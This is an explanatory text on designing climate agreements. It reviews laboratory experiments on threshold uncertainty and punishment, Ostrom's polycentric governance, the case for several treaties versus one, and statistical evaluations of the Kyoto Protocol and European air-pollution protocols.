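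In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), the same researchers looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents, net of the 5 cents it returns. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, each additional chip within that range lowers the probability of losing 15 euros by 1/*R*. Buying the chip pays only if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, which requires a range no wider than about 15.8 chips.

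| Position of the threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behaviour changed between a range of 10 chips and one of 20, as the formula predicted. In the second row, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. The first and last rows match the 2012 results and appear to come from the same groups, so they do not count as a replication.

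Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a replication in Australia, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. In their study, 240 people played Milinski's ten-round game, with proposals, pledges and a 90 per cent loss. Some groups learned more about the threshold halfway through, as governments might if scientists detected signs that a tipping point was near.

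| What groups knew about the threshold | Average amount paid | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed halfway to between $84 and $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed halfway to between $108 and $132 | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. The improvement from 42 to 61 per cent was not statistically significant with ten groups in each version. The vaguer warning didn't help. Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe, although each player's fair share was $22 instead of $20. Most groups aimed for the middle of the range and accepted a large risk of disaster.

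Uncertainty did less harm here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, where groups with the widest range had almost no chance of avoiding disaster. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that playing over several rounds helps. The ranges also explain part of the difference, because every dollar lowers the risk when the threshold can be as low as zero, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players had to buy 100 chips before they lowered it.

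Players might also pay to find out where the threshold is. In *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026) found in a mathematical model that cheap information helped groups succeed and expensive information made them fail more often. A player would never pay more for information than the contribution it might save. If buyers shared what they learned with the group, cooperation became established at lower levels of risk, but false information reduced success. They also describe a 2025 experiment by Xu and Stangenberg in which groups contributed more when players could buy exact information, and more still when everyone could see who had bought it.

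### Unequal wealth and distant benefits

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues studied what happens when some players have already paid more than others. They used Milinski's game with a 50 per cent risk, but a computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In equal groups, it charged each player 6 euros. In unequal groups, it charged three players 12 euros each, leaving them with 28 euros, and charged the other three nothing, leaving them with 40. Some groups could announce non-binding pledges.

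| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Five equal groups succeeded without pledges, compared with one in Milinski's experiment at the same risk. The forced payments may explain the difference. Once everyone had paid 6 euros, a player could expect to keep 17 euros if all stopped paying and 20 if all continued, whereas Milinski's players could expect 20 whether all paid or none did.

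In unequal groups, equal payments in the remaining rounds would leave a poor player with 14 euros, no more than if everybody stopped. A rich player would get 26 instead of 20, so the rich could afford to pay more and let the poor pay less. In successful groups they did, and rich and poor players each paid about 20 euros over the whole game. In failing groups, the rich paid about 13 and the poor 18. Rich players in successful groups also paid more from the first free round, 3.17 euros on average compared with 2.06 in failing groups.

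These pledges worked because players knew the target and had reason to keep their word. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* likewise found that communication improved results, although it didn't change the behavior of committed free-riders.

Climate policy is also difficult because the people who pay for it may not live to see the benefit. Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues tested this in a 2013 experiment. Each player started with 40 euros and could keep whatever they did not contribute. If the group's contributions reached 120 euros, each member earned another 45 euros. Otherwise, they had only a 10 per cent chance of getting it. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) reports the results.

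| What happened to the 45 euros | Groups that reached the target | Average amount paid by the group |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Paid after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Spent on planting oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

Impatience alone is unlikely to explain the second row. If the others do their part, a player gains by paying 20 euros unless they value money in seven weeks less than about half as much as money now. Some players may have doubted that others would wait. The third row measures something different. A player who contributed nothing kept 40 euros and one who paid a fair share kept 20, whatever the group did, so free-riding was the best choice for anyone interested only in money. The players still gave nearly half the target to benefit strangers, and one group reached 116 euros, according to Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*.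 In a later experiment, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues found that appealing to people's wish to leave a legacy makes them less inclined to neglect future generations (*Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*).

### What students can show about states

Because a laboratory game lets researchers change one feature and keep the rest the same, it provides good evidence on whether a mechanism works in the predicted direction. The finding that threshold uncertainty reduces cooperation is fairly secure, because it appeared in Germany and Australia and in both one-round and ten-round games. The success rates themselves are weak evidence about how governments would behave. Most versions had only ten groups, and five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

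Students spend money they have just received and bear the result themselves, whereas a minister spends other people's money, answers to voters and industries, and may be out of office before the damage arrives. Governments also have options that the players lacked, such as years of negotiation, trade threats and payments. They might therefore do better or worse than students. Tavoni and colleagues advised caution in applying their results for similar reasons, including that climate change harms countries unequally.

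The games also simplify the science. Players knew the exact range and the probabilities within it, while climate scientists disagree about both and expect several thresholds. According to Fernández Domingos and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that cooperation suffers particularly when players don't know the probabilities. The widest ranges used in the laboratory, however, may exaggerate the uncertainty that governments face.

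Barrett and Dannenberg argued that their results explain why governments agreed to limit warming to 2°C and then pledged too little to achieve it. The history of the climate talks fits this explanation but can't show that it is right, because the running example predicts too little abatement even without a threshold.

### Writing a treaty without a known threshold

If the natural threshold is unclear, negotiators can create a clear one. Barrett joked that a doomsday machine set to cause a catastrophe at a known concentration of greenhouse gases would solve the problem. Trade restrictions are a practical alternative, because a government can know in advance what it will lose by staying out of the agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg recommended them, along with technical standards that become more valuable as more countries adopt them. A minimum participation clause also gives countries an exact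 level of membership to reach.

The treaty's target should normally be near the safe end of the range scientists estimate for the threshold. Laboratory groups tended to settle on the middle, which leaves an even chance of disaster if all values in the range are equally likely. Negotiators can counter this by writing the more cautious target into the treaty and dividing it among countries, with the richest contributing early and visibly. They still need penalties or rewards to make countries meet the target, because a cautious one costs more to comply with. Benefits that arrive soon, such as export sales of clean technology, would help persuade voters who discount the distant future.

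Research that narrows the range of possible thresholds is worth funding jointly and publishing openly, but a treaty shouldn't depend on its success. In the experiments, uncertainty had to fall to within roughly 10 per cent of the threshold before behaviour changed much. Outside the laboratory, warning signs may fail to appear before a threshold or may appear when there is none, and they are clearest when little time is left to cut emissions. Governments therefore also have to prepare for crossing the threshold, for example by planning coastal defences for the sea-level rise that would follow the loss of an ice sheet.

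## Choosing between one global treaty and many smaller arrangements

A city that builds a sea wall protects its own residents, so the wall can be worth building without a treaty. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought that many emission cuts also bring enough local benefit for cities, regions and firms to start without one. She argued in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010) that a global treaty was still necessary, but that doing nothing until governments agreed on one was the riskiest course for everyone.

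### From city governments to the atmosphere

Under polycentric governance, many partly independent decision-making bodies at different levels act on the same problem. The idea comes from a 1961 article on American metropolitan areas by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren. Critics thought these areas had far too many overlapping governments. The three argued that "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other" could still work as a system if they took one another into account by competing, making contracts or using a central mechanism to settle disputes. Elinor Ostrom and colleagues later compared police departments and never found a large one that served residents better than smaller departments in the same area.

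Ostrom also studied communities that share fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. In 1990 she published eight "design principles" that long-lasting arrangements had in common and failed ones lacked. Only some of these principles hold for states that share the atmosphere.

| Design principle (later wording, shortened) | Does it hold for states and the climate? |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | No, because nobody can keep a country out of the atmosphere |
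| Rules suit local conditions, and those who gain more pay more | Partly, since the cheapest cuts are often in countries that gain little |
| Most of those affected can help change the rules | Yes for governments, which all take part in UN talks |
| Users, or people who answer to them, monitor the resource and its use | Partly, as when atmospheric measurements exposed the rise in CFC-11 |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated violations | Rarely, because few treaties have penalties |
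| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | No, because a state can refuse to go to court |
| The government lets users make their own rules | States need nobody's permission |
| Larger systems have several layers of organization | Yes, from cities to UN bodies |

In 2009 Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies that had tested the principles on local resources, and about two thirds supported them. Ostrom's group found no community that relied on the grim strategy of ending cooperation for good after one violation. Communities preferred small penalties they were willing to impose.

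### How small efforts can add up

Ostrom (2009) pointed out in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* that cutting emissions can also lower energy bills and clean the local air. Between 1979 and 2000, American metropolitan areas reduced fine-particle pollution by about a third. A study of 51 of them attributed about four months of extra life expectancy to the reduction.

In the running example, local benefits can triple abatement without reducing the need for a treaty. Suppose each unit of abatement is worth an extra 2 to the country that makes it. Without an agreement, each of the ten countries now abates 3 units instead of 1, but the best amount for the group also rises, from 10 units for each country to 12. Each country still falls 9 units short, and full cooperation would still add 405 to the combined payoff.

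Ostrom also expected more cooperation where people trust one another. This is more likely if they agree that behaviour has to change, receive reliable information, know who else has made a promise and can talk to at least some of the others. They also need to know that someone is checking whether promises are kept. A group of mayors can meet these conditions more easily than nearly 200 governments.

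Small arrangements also let governments learn by trial and error. In 2008 Berkeley, California, offered to pay the up-front cost of solar panels and recover the money through an extra property tax over 20 years. Within ten minutes, owners had applied for the whole $1.5 million set aside for the pilot. Colorado passed a law allowing its towns to run similar schemes. In 2005, 18 large cities sent representatives to London to study measures such as the charge for driving in the city centre.

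Copying also creates a free-rider problem, because the first city pays for a failed experiment and every other city learns from it for free. As with other best-shot goods, too few cities may volunteer to go first. Ostrom wanted large funders to pay for evaluating the experiments as well as running them.

A single large authority can also put an entire resource at risk with one mistake. In the late 1980s, fishers in Newfoundland warned that the northern cod were close to collapse. The Canadian government trusted its own model, which scientists later found to be flawed, and the stock collapsed in 1992.

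### What people do in public goods experiments

Ostrom's case also rests on evidence that people cooperate more than self-interest predicts. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a review of 12 experiments in which contributing nothing was always the most profitable choice. Players contributed 40 to 60 per cent of their money on average at first, but by the last round 73 per cent of them contributed nothing.

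In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) found that contributions fall over repeated rounds because many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute slightly less than the others, not because players gradually learn that free-riding earns them more. Suppose all players start at 10 tokens and then give 90 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round. By the tenth round, they each give 3.9 tokens, although none of them set out to give nothing.

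Fehr and Gächter tested whether punishment could stop this decline. Groups of four played ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. In another ten rounds, players could also pay to reduce the income of anyone in their group. Punishing brought no financial benefit in the last round, so purely selfish players would not have punished then. By the same reasoning, they would not have punished or contributed in earlier rounds.

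| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New groups every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Contributions changed as soon as punishment was introduced or removed, regardless of which version players tried first. But higher contributions don't necessarily make players better off, because punishment costs both the punisher and the punished money. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. In the main set of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of players' money but lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where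 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes fully.

The effect of punishment varied widely around the average. In a second set of experiments, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in one version of the game and lowered them from 0.72 to 0.40 in another. The feature of the game that best predicted this effect was whether players could communicate.

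Ostrom reports in *Beyond Markets and States* that letting people talk reduces overuse of a shared resource, even when their promises are not binding. In experiments that Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published in 1992, eight players who could fine one another but not talk spent so much on fines that their net earnings fell. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned 90 per cent of the maximum after paying the fines. This suggests that treaty members should agree on penalties beforehand instead of leaving each government to retaliate as it likes.

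### From villages to states

Barrett objected that Ostrom's local cases have "at the very least a potential for central intervention". For example, Ostrom's 1990 study begins with a fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, where national legislation had given the local cooperative authority to manage fishing. The 1961 definition of polycentricity has the same limitation, since independent cities can ask a higher authority to settle their disputes, but states can't count on having one.

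Local rules can develop without a strong central government. Ostrom noted that people in the Rhine delta set up thousands of independent water boards from the eleventh century on. But keeping out floods is close to a weakest-link problem, so the water boards are weaker evidence about a good that depends on everyone's total effort.

Central intervention may also work badly. In an experiment in Colombia, people from five villages decided how much to harvest from a forest after talking face to face. People from five other villages couldn't talk but faced a rule against overharvesting, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection. They harvested more than those who could talk. This counts against weak outside enforcement but doesn't show what strong enforcement would have done.

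Barrett's objection is weaker for cities and firms because they have a government above them. A national government can turn a city's promise into law or fine a firm that breaks its promise. Polycentric governance is therefore most likely to be enforced inside countries, where Barrett's theory of treaties was not meant to apply.

Local efforts still face leakage. Ostrom acknowledged that Europe's carbon market might drive chemical plants to countries with weaker rules. If a region cuts its emissions by 10 million tonnes and 3 million reappear elsewhere, global emissions still fall by 7 million tonnes, so leakage reduces the benefit of acting alone but rarely eliminates it. Ostrom added that some of these problems would also arise under a global treaty.

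Policies at different levels of government can also cancel one another out. In Europe's carbon market, a plant can sell the emission allowances it doesn't need. If a city helps a local power station cut its emissions, another plant may buy the spare allowances and emit more. The city's effort lowers total emissions only if the authorities also reduce the number of allowances.

### What several treaties can achieve

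Countries could form several treaties instead of joining one. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) compares the two designs using treaties that members would not want to renegotiate after a violation, and favours two regional agreements over a single global one.

Barrett's game with five countries, β = δ = 3 and γ = 4 shows why two treaties can help. Suppose four countries cooperate under a single treaty and one of them cheats. If the other three get even by letting only the offender cooperate, each receives a payoff of 3. Each would receive 8 by forgiving the offender, so they forgive.

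Now suppose the same four countries form two treaties of two. If one country cheats, only its partner responds, and the other pair continues to cooperate. The partner gets 9 by punishing and 8 by forgiving, so the threat is credible. The two treaties give the five countries a combined payoff of 44. A single treaty that passes the same test can have only two members and gives the five countries 22.

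This result holds only if the two treaties stay separate. While one pair carries out the punishment, each member of the other pair loses 3. They would gladly pay the punisher a little more than 1 to forgive the offender, and the threat would no longer deter anyone. Regions that constantly trade and negotiate with one another may find it hard to stay out of each other's disputes.

A second treaty makes less difference when countries play the membership game only once. A VoxEU column describes a model by Osmani and Tol, who added the condition that no member gains by switching between treaties. They found that a second treaty makes a noticeable difference when there are few countries, but hardly any when there are many.

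The same pattern holds in the running example. Each treaty can still have at most three members, because an outsider's benefit from one treaty does not depend on how many others exist. The table shows what share of the gain from full cooperation the treaties achieve.

| Countries | One treaty | Two treaties | As many treaties as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 63% | 63% |
| 10 | 12% | 24% | 36% |
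| 20 | 3% | 6% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 2% |

With 200 countries, even 67 treaties achieve almost nothing, because the members of each treaty ignore the benefits to at least 197 other countries. The VoxEU column suggests negotiating only among the twenty or so largest emitters, so that two or three competing treaties would still lower emissions if the talks broke down. In the running example, three treaties among twenty identical countries would achieve 9 per cent of the possible gain. Osmani and Tol consider countries that differ from one another, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the example gives little reason to expect a large improvement.

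Other models let players create institutions that punish free-riders. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) examined how different kinds of sanctions emerge when failure to cooperate risks a collective loss. Their *Cooperation Dynamics of Polycentric Climate Governance* (2015) found that several punishing institutions were more efficient than a single global one. This supports Ostrom where a local body can impose a penalty, but a regional group of states first has to solve the problem Barrett raised, that a member can leave to avoid punishment.

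### What cities, regions and firms have delivered

Ostrom's 2010 article lists many promises to cut emissions but fewer measured results. The mayors of 1,026 American cities had pledged to cut emissions to at least 5 per cent below their 1990 level, and California aimed for a 25 per cent cut by 2020.

| Effort | Reported result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| London, 2003 to 2006 | Carbon dioxide down 20% | Better vehicle technology contributed, and the figure comes from Wikipedia |
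| Oberlin College dormitories | Electricity use down 32% | One college, whose students received feedback and incentives |
| EU countries with Kyoto targets, 1990 to 2005 | Carbon dioxide down 2% | The EU's carbon market opened only in 2005 |
| Carbon market of ten north-eastern US states | Emissions down in all ten | The auctions began during a recession |

Carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol give more reason for caution. Some refrigerant manufacturers appear to have produced HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, mainly to be paid for destroying it. Buyers spent more than €4.7 billion on these credits, although destroying the gas would have cost about €100 million. A review of 93 randomly chosen projects found that, in most cases, the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge.

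All these figures are at least sixteen years old, and most come from the first years of a programme. They show that some local measures can work, but not that pledges by cities, regions and firms add up to a large cut in world emissions. An up-to-date assessment would need to compare emissions from cities, regions and firms that made pledges with emissions from similar ones that did not, and check whether the cuts moved pollution elsewhere.

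### When to choose which design

*Contrasting future paths for an evolving global climate regime* compares national emission targets with a set of loosely coordinated agreements, each covering one part of the problem with its own means of enforcement. Targets may achieve a given cut more cheaply, because each country can look for the cheapest reductions anywhere in its economy, but the separate agreements would probably sustain more abatement overall. A treaty on refrigerants can restrict trade in them, and one on shipping can close ports to ships that break the rules, but neither threat suits an economy-wide target.

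One global agreement is better when a single country can prevent success, as in disease eradication. It is also better when production would easily move to countries outside the agreement, or when trade restrictions are credible only with many members. The Montreal Protocol needed wide membership for the last two reasons.

Smaller treaties suit regional pollution and problems that a handful of countries can largely solve themselves. They can also be a first step towards a global treaty. In Weber's coordination experiments, groups that started small and let newcomers see their record sometimes kept cooperating as they grew. But where countries gain by free-riding, members of a small treaty need something to offer newcomers or withhold from outsiders, because outsiders can also see from a good record how much they can gain without joining.

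Cities and regions should cut emissions without waiting for a treaty when the local benefits cover the cost. National governments can help by letting them experiment, paying for independent evaluation, and lowering the national emission limit when local cuts exceed those assumed in setting it. Negotiators should still ask each country for more than its cities and firms would do anyway, because local decisions leave out the benefits to other countries.

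## Checking whether a treaty changed what states do

The effect of a treaty is the difference between what states did and what they would have done without it. Researchers can't observe the second, called the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it, and different methods can give different answers for the same treaty.

### Why a high compliance rate proves little

Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries promised that their greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012 would average 5.2 per cent below the 1990 level. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, report that of the 36 countries that fully took part, only nine emitted more than they had promised. Those nine used the protocol's flexibility mechanisms, which let a country buy spare allowances or pay for cuts elsewhere.

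The countries most likely to miss their targets are not in this record, because the United States stayed out and Canada withdrew in 2011. Some of the remaining targets were also very easy to meet, because many eastern European countries were already far below their Kyoto limits when they accepted them. In *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, Almer and Winkler (2015) estimate that the economic collapse that began in 1989 had reduced Poland's annual emissions by 2000 by an amount equal to 42 to 63 per cent of their 1989 level, depending on the comparison used.

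A treaty can also have a large effect despite poor compliance. Suppose a country in the running example promises 10 units of abatement, delivers 6 and would have provided 1 without the treaty. It has delivered only 60 per cent of what it promised, but the treaty has raised its abatement by 5 units.

### Three ways to estimate the counterfactual

**Difference-in-differences** compares the change among members with the change among outsiders over the same period. In this example, both groups start with emissions of 100.

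| | Before the treaty | After the treaty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Outsiders | 100 | 110 | +10 |

If members' emissions fall by 10 while outsiders' rise by 10, the estimated effect of the treaty is −10 − 10 = −20. This is right only if members' emissions would also have risen by 10 without the treaty. If members' emissions were already falling by 5 in each period while outsiders' were rising by 10, the treaty's real effect is −5, a quarter of the estimate. This error is a serious risk because countries whose emissions are already falling have the least to lose by joining.

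**Synthetic control** compares each member with its own weighted average of outsiders, with weights chosen to match the member's emissions before the treaty. Suppose a member's emissions rose from 100 to 104 before the treaty, while outsider X's rose from 100 to 110 and outsider Y's stayed at 100. A mix of 40 per cent X and 60 per cent Y matches the member. If X later reaches 120 and Y stays at 100, the mix reaches 108, so a member that emits 105 is 3 below its counterfactual.

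Researchers judge whether such a gap could be due to chance by pretending that each outsider had joined and calculating its gap in the same way. The method fails if no mix of outsiders resembles the member, or if something unrelated to the treaty later happens to the outsiders with the largest weights.

An **instrumental variable** is a feature that makes countries more likely to join a treaty but has no other connection to their emissions. Suppose 80 per cent of countries with the feature join, compared with 30 per cent of the rest, and countries with the feature emit 4 per cent less on average. The feature changes membership for half of the countries, so the estimated effect of membership is 4/0.5 = 8 per cent. But if the feature itself lowers emissions by 2 per cent, the true effect is 2/0.5 = 4 per cent. Statistical tests can show whether the feature predicts membership, but they can't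 prove that it affects emissions only through membership.

### Did the Kyoto Protocol cut emissions?

Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, used membership of the International Criminal Court as an instrument for accepting a Kyoto target. They reasoned that governments willing to join one multilateral project are more willing to join another, and that a court for war crimes has no direct effect on carbon dioxide. In the 2011 manuscript version, ratifying the court's statute made a country about 44 percentage points more likely to have a Kyoto target. Their other instruments were the membership of other countries, especially large and nearby ones, and each country's past population growth.

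| | Aichele and Felbermayr | Almer and Winkler |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with targets | 27, in a sample of 40 | 15, all Western |
| Periods compared | 1997–2000 and 2004–2007 | Each year from ratification to 2010, after matching on earlier years |
| Comparison | Countries without targets, with instruments for membership | Weighted averages of countries without targets, or of US states |
| Result | Emissions about 7% lower | No lasting cut in any country |

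Between Aichele and Felbermayr's two periods, emissions per person rose by about 4 per cent in countries with targets and 20 per cent in the others. Most of that gap disappeared once they allowed for economic growth and other differences. A later article, *The Effect of the Kyoto Protocol on Carbon Emissions* (2013), estimated that the protocol reduced emissions by about 10 per cent, but the result was only moderately statistically significant.

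Almer and Winkler considered such results spurious. Before 1997, emissions had been roughly stable in industrial countries but rising in others, so the two groups were already diverging. When Almer and Winkler matched the earlier trends, the effect vanished. Starting the comparison in 1997, when countries adopted the protocol, or in 2004, just before it took effect, made little difference.

The instrument may not fully solve this problem. China, India and the United States stayed out of the court and had no binding Kyoto targets, so court membership, like having a Kyoto target, partly separates fast-growing economies from the rest. Aichele and Felbermayr accounted for China separately and checked their instruments with statistical tests, but a factor that causes both court membership and slow emissions growth could still bias the estimate.

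Almer and Winkler also suspected that eastern Europe's economic collapse had inflated the earlier estimates, so they left the region out. The collapse probably explains only part of the disagreement, because Aichele and Felbermayr's comparison starts in 1997, after the worst of it.

The synthetic controls also have weaknesses. When built from US states, the synthetic Portugal is entirely Nevada, and the synthetic Great Britain is 77 per cent Delaware and 23 per cent Nevada. When built from other countries, the synthetic France is 60 per cent Singapore. These mixes followed the countries' past emissions fairly well, but there is little reason to expect Nevada and Portugal to respond alike to a recession or a change in fuel prices.

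Some of the results are implausible as effects of a treaty. Norway's emissions in 2010 were 77 points above those of its mix of US states, on a scale where base-year emissions are 100. Across all 15 countries, that comparison produced one significant single-year reduction and 26 significant increases. Kyoto is unlikely to have raised emissions so often, so the comparison was probably flawed in some years. Almer and Winkler got similar results without Delaware and Nevada, so those two states can't fully explain them.

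The test could also easily have missed a real cut of 7 per cent in a single country. A gap counted as significant only if it was larger, relative to the earlier matching error, than the gaps for all 19 untreated comparison places. Canada was 13 points above its US mix in 2010, and even that gap wasn't significant.

Pooling the countries makes a small average effect easier to detect. *The Kyoto protocol* (2019), by Nada Maamoun, used a generalized form of synthetic control to compare industrial countries with a "No-Kyoto" scenario, and presented the protocol as a hidden success. The method estimates the common forces that drive emissions in all the countries and how strongly each country responds to them. A country such as Portugal therefore doesn't have to resemble a mix of other countries, but the method assumes that each country would have kept responding in the same way without the treaty.

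Timing limits all of this evidence. Kyoto capped emissions from 2008 to 2012. Aichele and Felbermayr's data end in 2007, so they could measure only what countries did before the caps applied. Almer and Winkler's data end in 2010, and the last two years include a deep recession.

### Cuts at home and emissions abroad

A country can also cut its own emissions by importing goods it used to make. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore estimated each country's carbon footprint, which is its domestic emissions plus those from producing its imports, minus those from producing its exports. Suppose a country emits 100 units, and its imports account for 20 and its exports for 10, so its footprint is 110. If it then cuts domestic emissions to 93 by importing goods that cause another 7 units abroad, its footprint stays at 110.

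"Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations" found that Kyoto targets lowered countries' domestic emissions but had no measurable effect on their carbon footprints. The ratio of net carbon imports to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. The paper concluded that the protocol had at best no effect on world emissions.

The size of the shift is uncertain. In the example, moving 7 units abroad raises net carbon imports from 10 to about 18 per cent of domestic emissions, a rise of 8 points. The estimated rise of 14 points is more than a one-for-one shift would produce. China also joined the World Trade Organization just before most countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports grew quickly. This growth would bias the comparison if, for reasons unrelated to climate policy, countries with targets increased their imports from China more than others did.

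Together, the studies are compatible with anything from no effect to a cut of about a tenth in members' own emissions. The effect on world emissions was probably smaller.

### The European treaties on air pollution

In the 1960s scientists began to link acid lakes in Scandinavia to sulphur from continental Europe. Countries in Europe and North America responded with the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. The convention set no numerical targets, but later protocols did. The Helsinki Protocol (1985) covered sulphur dioxide, the Sofia Protocol (1988) covered nitrogen oxides, and the Geneva Protocol (1991) covered volatile organic compounds, which help form smog.

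Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova evaluated the Helsinki Protocol in 2005, taking into account that countries had chosen whether to join. Later researchers disagree about what they found. Aichele and Felbermayr cite their study as evidence of a significant reduction in emissions, while Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, lists it among the studies that found no effect. The descriptions probably differ because emissions fell in the countries that ratified, but Ringquist and Kostadinova did not attribute the fall to the protocol.

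In 2011, Arild Aakvik and Sigve Tjøtta found no effect on sulphur emissions. In 2013, Vollenweider used difference-in-differences and found no effect on either sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides. But in 2005, Espen Bratberg and colleagues had estimated that the Sofia Protocol cut emissions by about 2 per cent a year.

Isaksen reached a much more favourable conclusion using synthetic controls and global emissions data from 1970 to 2008. The larger dataset included countries outside the convention, such as Australia and Japan, for comparison, and covered years well before the protocols. The analysis left out Germany and the countries most affected by the Soviet collapse.

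| Protocol | Start of the comparison | Reduction after five years | Reduction after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki (sulphur dioxide) | 1980 | 23% | 22% |
| Sofia (nitrogen oxides) | 1987 | 11% | 18% |
| Geneva (volatile organic compounds) | 1990 | 15% | 20% |

Isaksen traced much of the disagreement over Helsinki to two choices. The first is how researchers handle differences in countries' emission trends. Aakvik and Tjøtta gave each country its own trend line so that emissions that were already falling would not count as a success for the treaty. But if a treaty lowers emissions a little more every year, its effect also looks like a trend, and the method removes that effect too.

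The second choice is the starting date. Isaksen started in 1980 because the protocol measured cuts from that year and because the 1979 convention might already have influenced governments. When the comparison starts in 1987, the year the protocol took effect, the estimate is small and not significant.

The whole gap for Helsinki had opened by 1985, when countries signed the protocol. Isaksen attributes this to the convention and the negotiations, but acknowledges that the gap could also have appeared because countries that had already cut their sulphur emissions then signed a treaty that gave them credit for it. The results for Sofia and Geneva are better evidence of an effect, because those comparisons start only a year before the protocols and the gap kept growing.

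Isaksen used the same basic method as Almer and Winkler, so method alone can't explain why the air pollution protocols look more successful than Kyoto. One plausible reason is that cutting sulphur and smog protects people near the source within a few years. These local benefits make a treaty easier to keep, but they also mean governments would have made more of the cuts without one.

The protocols may also have affected carbon dioxide emissions, though the direction is not obvious. A power station that switches from coal to gas emits less sulphur and less carbon dioxide, but one that installs scrubbers to remove sulphur uses extra energy and so emits more carbon dioxide. Slechten and Verardi's *Measuring the impact of multiple air-pollution agreements on global CO2 emissions* covers 150 countries from 1970 to 2008. Mostly the same countries ratified the seven protocols with emission targets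 within a short time, so the paper estimates the average effect of ratifying one more protocol.

Each additional protocol lowered carbon dioxide emissions by 2.4 per cent at first. About 71 per cent of a change in one year carried over into the next, so the long-run effect is 2.4/(1 − 0.706), or about 8.2 per cent. The study used how far a country had gone towards abolishing the death penalty as an instrument for ratification, treating this as a sign of commitment to universal values.

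That instrument is open to doubt because several eastern European countries abolished the death penalty at about the time their heavy industry collapsed. Slechten and Verardi found a similar effect when they excluded the economies in transition, which answers part of the objection. But their estimates imply that carbon dioxide emissions in the European Union would have been 41 per cent higher in 2008 without the protocols, which is a very large side effect for treaties aimed at other gases. A favourable side effect is plausible, but it is probably smaller.

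### What 224 evaluations found

Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed evaluations of treaties of every kind. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality evaluations in a meta-analysis.

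In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design feature linked to better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such link. Treaties negotiated by larger groups tended to achieve less.

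The finding on enforcement agrees with Barrett's argument that treaties need a way to deter free-riding, but it doesn't come from an experiment. States may accept sanctions mainly when they already expect to comply, which would make sanctions look more effective than they are. Or they may insist on sanctions where the temptation to cheat is greatest, which would hide some of the benefit.

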